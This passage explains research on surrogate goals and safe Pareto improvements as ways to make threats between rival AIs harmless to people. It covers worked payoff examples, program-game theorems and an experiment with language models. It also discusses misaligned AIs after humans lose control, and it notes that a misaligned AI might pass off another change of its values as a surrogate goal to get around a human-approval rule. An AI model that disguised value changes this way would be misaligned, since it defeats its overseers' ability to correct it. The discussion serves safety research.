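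DiGiovanni's standard is what an ideal evaluator would expect after considering every consequence. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that people might be able to work out that evaluator's verdict indirectly, much as patients trust a doctor's choice of treatment without understanding the medicine. But nobody yet has the kind of experience with wars between AIs that a doctor has with illness, and the people who have studied such wars the most disagree with one another.

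Cluelessness about the distant future doesn't make every choice arbitrary. The summary of DiGiovanni's argument says the argument applies only to impartial altruism and doesn't imply that nothing matters. A person who couldn't reach a conclusion from h and k would still have ordinary moral reasons to keep their promises and not to start a war that would probably kill people.

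## Whether rival AIs can make threats harmless

A conflict world would be a better choice if its AIs could compete without using human suffering as a weapon. In an earlier example, conflict added 4 percentage points to the chance of recovery and 1 point to the chance of an outcome worse than extinction, so it was the better choice only if k was below 4. Suppose executed threats account for 1 point of the conflict world's 1.2% risk of such an outcome, and the AIs make four fifths of those threats harmless. The risk falls to 0.4%, which is 0.2 points above the unified order's, and the break-even value of k rises to 20.

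The most developed proposals change what happens when one AI refuses a demand and the other carries out its threat, but leave the rivalry and the demands as they are.

### A harmless target

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that someone gives an agent, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent's principal (the person or group it acts for) really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the basic idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann published it under its present name a year later. Yudkowsky's decoy, the meaningless string of characters, is a similar idea that he reached independently.

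Picture an AI that protects the people of a city. A rival demands resources worth 10 and threatens to torment the people if the AI refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost the rival 20, and the AI would count it as a loss of 40. The AI concedes to such threats 80% of the time, and the rival follows through after half of the refusals, so one threat in ten ends in torment. On average, the threat gains the rival

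0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.

Now suppose that, before any threat arrives, the AI's developers make it hate something nobody else cares about. Baumann's example is a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. The AI counts the making of such a sphere as a loss of 40, the same as the torment of the city, and the rival would lose 19 by making one. Threatening to make a sphere therefore gains the rival 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 19 = 6.1 on average, slightly more than threatening the people, so it switches. If the AI concedes, it loses 10 as before. If it refuses and the rival follows through, the rival makes a sphere instead of harming the people.

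The AI has to concede to sphere threats exactly as often as it conceded to threats against people. If it conceded only 70% of the time, the rival would gain 4.15 from a sphere threat and would go back to threatening the people. If it conceded 90% of the time, the rival would gain 8.05. The people would be safe, but the rival would gain more from threats than before, so the AI would face more of them and lose more resources. Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it leaves threats exactly as attractive as they were.

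A threatener may also want to make a bigger threat, and could do so by threatening the people and the sphere together. Baumann therefore suggests making the AI hate larger spheres more, so that the threatener can threaten to create a larger sphere instead.

Costs are harder to control. Better mining could make platinum cheap, and *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* warns that neither side may know exactly how attractive the two threats are relative to each other. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models what a mistake costs the target. It assumes that the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get if talks failed. If carrying out the threat costs the target T and the threatener C, and α measures how credible the threat is, the target pays

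R = α × (T − C) / 2.

With T at 40, C at 20 and α at 0.5, the target pays 5. If the sphere turns out to cost the rival only 10, the target pays 7.5. A badly calibrated surrogate goal can still protect the people, but the target pays more.

### Why the rival has to believe it

A rival threatens what it thinks the AI cares about, so if it suspects that the AI's hatred of spheres is a ruse, it will threaten the people instead. Baumann points out that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, provided the AI still responds to threats against people as it did before.

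Even a little doubt can be enough to make the rival prefer threatening people to threatening the sphere. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is pretending, in which case it would refuse every sphere threat. The rival then expects the AI to concede 72% of the time, and a sphere threat is worth 7.2 − 0.14 × 19, or about 4.5. For the rival to prefer the sphere threat again, the sphere would have to cost it less than about 8.6 to make, compared with 20 for tormenting the people. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's 2026 plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests compensating doubtful threateners in this way. But lowering the sphere's cost also makes threats more profitable for rivals who have no doubts.

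An AI that has already adopted a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns about the goal can use it for extortion. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. Advanced AIs might solve the problem by letting rivals run accurate simulations of them, or developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

### Keeping the bargaining and replacing the war

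*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalises surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements, which leave all the agents better off no matter how they would have bargained. In its main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a negotiator who can demand the desert or give it up, with or without raising an army.

| | Both demand | Only one demands | Neither demands |
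| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both raise armies | −3 each | 2 for the one that demands, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Neither raises an army | 1 each | 2 for the one that demands, 0 for the other | 1 each |

A country with an army can invade one without, gaining 5 while its victim loses 5, so neither country would disarm alone. But the two can agree to tell their negotiators to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The negotiators then face the same choice as before. Whenever they would have started a war, they now make rival claims to the desert without fighting, and each country gets 1.

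This argument assumes that the negotiators never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they behave the same way in two games with the same structure. It doesn't require a forecast of how often they would clash. Letting a simulation decide a war, as in Powell's example, can work similarly if both sides bargain as though the war would be real.

Rivals may reject a fair split because each expects to do better without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a game of Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, both will reject a coin toss that decides who has to. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because each driver can go on expecting the other to swerve.

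Rivals may not need to read each other's code to make threats harmless. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that the other side can check afterwards by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use certain options. They also study token games, in which the players commit in advance to what they will actually do for each result, then act out their dispute, for instance by writing their moves on paper.

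Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later work adds an outside bettor. In one of their games, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a total of 6. The drivers could agree that if their written moves lead to a crash, they will avoid it and pay an outsider 24. Each driver would still end up with −9, so both have the same reason to be careful as before. But they can charge the outsider in advance for the chance to win 24, which is worth two thirds of a unit if each driver dares one time in six. Under mild assumptions, a scheme like this can help in almost any game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. However, AIs at war might not be able to find an outsider they both trust.

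Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games in which the players could pay each other produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because each side could ask for more of the gain.

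### A limit on how badly bargaining can fail

If two AIs insist on different improvements, they may still fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025; first presented in 2024) gives a partial solution for players that act through programs that can read each other's code.

In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. This can easily happen because each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way.

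A renegotiation program starts from the strategy its owner would otherwise have used. It reads the other program to check whether it also renegotiates, and works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If the result would be wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they fall back on their original strategies.

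To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. A rule known to both then picks an outcome that appears in both sets. An outcome is efficient if no alternative is better for one player without being worse for another. Each program adds outcomes that raise the other player's payoff to the least it could get in any efficient outcome, and no higher. These additions give the other player no reason to bargain harder, since it gains nothing beyond that minimum.

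If both programs do this, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, each gets at least 1. The theorem itself shows only that no player expects to lose by adding these outcomes. The guarantee follows if players add them whenever they don't expect to lose by it.

DiGiovanni describes the guarantee as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. An agent could still get less than a fair share, because when two AIs are dividing a prize, the efficient outcome one of them likes least is usually the one in which its rival takes everything. Full concession could be a terrible loss for the AI that protects the city, but if it would still prefer this to the torment of the people, the guarantee rules out the torment.

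The method's assumptions are demanding. Players must know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently, and be able to verify what the other program would have done in other circumstances. They must also be certain that nobody will punish them for offering to renegotiate. Real rivals would probably have private information about their strength and resolve. DiGiovanni and colleagues think the method could extend to such cases but leave this for later work.

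DiGiovanni has since described a flaw in the program behind the theorem, crediting Lukas Finnveden with finding it. The program offers its fallback to any rival that uses the same general kind of program, even one that starts to bargain harder. Such a rival has little to lose by demanding more, so the assumption that nobody will exploit the offer is doubtful. The natural repair is to withdraw the offer from rivals that respond to it by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

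### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could respond to a harmless threat as they would to a real one. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. Each of their 101 scenarios had an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company pressures a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about his restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money.

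The researchers compared four methods on models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

- They explained the surrogate goal in a prompt and asked the model to adopt it.
- They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means training it further on examples, so that it would respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- They split the task into three separate queries. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without knowing about the original.
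- They used the same three steps but fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat under each method with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one, using the squared difference as their main measure. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 scenarios.

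The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 situations in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. An AI with this surrogate goal might waste effort campaigning against an artwork that involves burning banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5% when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when they didn't. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it achieves a good match with few side effects.

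These results support only part of the argument. The experiment didn't test whether threateners would switch targets, because no rival in it had to choose which threat to make. The researchers also had to instruct the models to behave like plausible targets, because some tended never to give in and others gave in even to pointless threats. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might find the task easier.

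The three-step method could also lack credibility. It relies on surrounding code to translate the threat before the model responds, and the model itself gives no weight to burnt money. A rival would therefore need proof that the code was in place and that nobody would remove it after a threat. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which may be harder to undo, but a rival would still have to check that the training had worked.

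### Why rivals might refuse or take advantage

Making conflict less harmful can encourage people to risk it, much as insurance can make a driver careless. In an earlier example, two AIs each demanded 60 or 40 out of 100, and if both demanded 60, they clashed and got 10 each. Well-informed AIs clashed in 16% of their disputes. If a safe Pareto improvement raised what each got from a clash to 30, demanding 60 would be better than demanding 40 whenever the other AI was more than one-third likely to demand 40. The AIs would then clash in 44% of their disputes, and each would still get only 40 on average.

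The extra clashes might not hurt anyone if both AIs used the improvement. But an AI that had raised its demand because it expected a harmless clash might meet a rival that had opted out, and their conflict would then be harmful.

DiGiovanni discusses two ways to prevent this. An AI could make the same demand whether or not its rival takes part, so that agreeing to the improvement never leaves the rival in a worse bargaining position. A stricter rule is to make the demand the AI would have made had it known in advance that its rival would refuse. An AI that demands 60% either way follows the first rule, but it breaks the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the rival would refuse. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the stricter rule is necessary.

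A rival might also deliberately opt out of safe Pareto improvements and bargain harder against AIs that use them. An AI could deter this by offering its fallback only to rivals that don't do so. This works if AIs respond to the details of each other's commitments. It may fail if they fear that looking at those details would leave them open to exploitation, and so respond to something cruder, such as whether a rival uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

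Committing too early is another danger. If an AI binds itself to a tough demand before adopting a surrogate goal, its rival may suspect that it chose the demand knowing it would lose nothing if refused. An AI that adopts the surrogate goal first still has something to lose when it chooses its demands. A hasty commitment could therefore remove the rival's reason to cooperate, even if cooperation would benefit both AIs.

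Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The company could make an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. The exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned AI might try to describe another change of values as a surrogate goal.

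DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but thinks this is uncertain enough to warrant work on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Its researchers have found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, though they can help with some tasks.

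### Refusing every threat

An AI that never gave in to threats would be simpler to build than one with a carefully calibrated surrogate goal, and it would keep the resources that rivals could still extort from an AI with such a goal.

Refusing all threats has a drawback when some rivals don't believe the AI will refuse. Suppose 100 rivals are considering a threat against the people of the city. If the policy deters 95 of them, the other five make their threats and the AI refuses them all. If they follow through half the time, an average of 2.5 threats end in torment. With a surrogate goal, all 100 rivals might make threats, but if 90 threatened the sphere instead, only ten would threaten the people. The AI would concede to eight of those ten and refuse the other two, one of which, on average, would end in torment.

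In this example, the surrogate goal protects people better, but the AI makes 800 in concessions that it would have avoided by refusing. If refusal deterred 99 of the 100 rivals, however, only half a threat on average would end in torment, and refusal would both protect people better and avoid the concessions. The choice depends on whether it is easier to convince rivals that an AI will never concede or that it truly hates platinum spheres.

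Threateners might punish an AI for having a policy of refusing threats, so Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal first to direct the punishment at that goal. Oesterheld and colleagues describe combining a surrogate goal with giving in less often to threats against what the AI really values. This gives rivals a stronger reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead. But a rival that overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, would be refused more often and might carry out more threats against the AI's real values.

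A firm policy of refusal also requires the AI to tell threats from trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. If a rival was going to tear down the city for its materials but offered to spare it in return for something else, an AI that mistook the offer for a threat and refused would let the people die.

### Rivals that want the harm

A surrogate goal works because the threatener wants a concession and doesn't care how it gets one. It wouldn't work against a sadistic AI, which wants people to suffer and wouldn't be satisfied by making a platinum sphere instead.

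Milder spite can cause the same problem. In an earlier example, an AI that got one unit of satisfaction for every two its opponent lost could inflict a harm of 40 and end up no worse off. If it simply enjoyed frustrating its opponent's goals, a sphere the opponent hated might satisfy it just as well. But if its satisfaction came from the suffering of the people its opponent cared about, making the sphere would leave it 19 units worse off, while tormenting them would leave it no worse off, so it would have no reason to switch to the sphere.

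Spite weakens DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee in a similar way. If a rival enjoys tormenting people enough, torment can be part of an efficient outcome, because every outcome without it would be worse for the rival. The protecting AI's worst efficient outcome might then be worse than extinction, and the guarantee would allow it.

Training AIs not to be spiteful addresses this directly. One way to try, suggested by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, is for developers to stop rewarding AIs for beating each other. A developer could do this without any rival's agreement and without proving anything to anyone. It would also reduce the danger from a single AI ruler, which surrogate goals do little about when the ruler is cruel. But it protects people only from that developer's own AI, and it might not work if the AI had learned vengefulness from human writing instead of from competitive games.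 An AI without spite could still make threats for gain, so this training complements surrogate goals but doesn't replace them.

### What people without control could gain

People may benefit from these methods even if they no longer control any AI. A misaligned AI that cared about people would have its own reasons to protect them from extortion, and its rivals would lose nothing by threatening something else. In the earlier example, where a friendly AI made both rescue and hostage-taking more likely, conflict was better than extinction only if k was below 4. If surrogate goals made half of the worst outcomes harmless without affecting recovery, that limit would rise to 8.

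Surrogate goals would do less to protect people whom an AI coerces directly because, as Baumann notes, humans can't easily change their own goals. An engineer can't make herself dread the creation of a platinum sphere as much as harm to her family, so an AI that needs her help would have no reason to threaten her with the sphere instead.

A safe Pareto improvement can still be bad for people outside the bargain. It leaves every player at least as well off, but humans who have lost control may not be players. Two AIs that care only about their data centres might agree to flood a coastline that neither values instead of attacking the data centres. Both AIs would be better off, but the people living on the coast would drown. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that third parties complicate surrogate goals, though in their example the real threat involves a third party and the substitute does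 not.

The choice of improvement also affects humanity's chance of recovery. Two AIs that let a simulation settle their war would not weaken each other, so humanity would have less chance to recover. An example from DiGiovanni would preserve more of that chance. One AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If neither backs down, they agree to fight for control without the device. People could still die in that fight, and the winner might be cruel, but humanity would keep whatever chance it had of recovering after the AIs had weakened each other.
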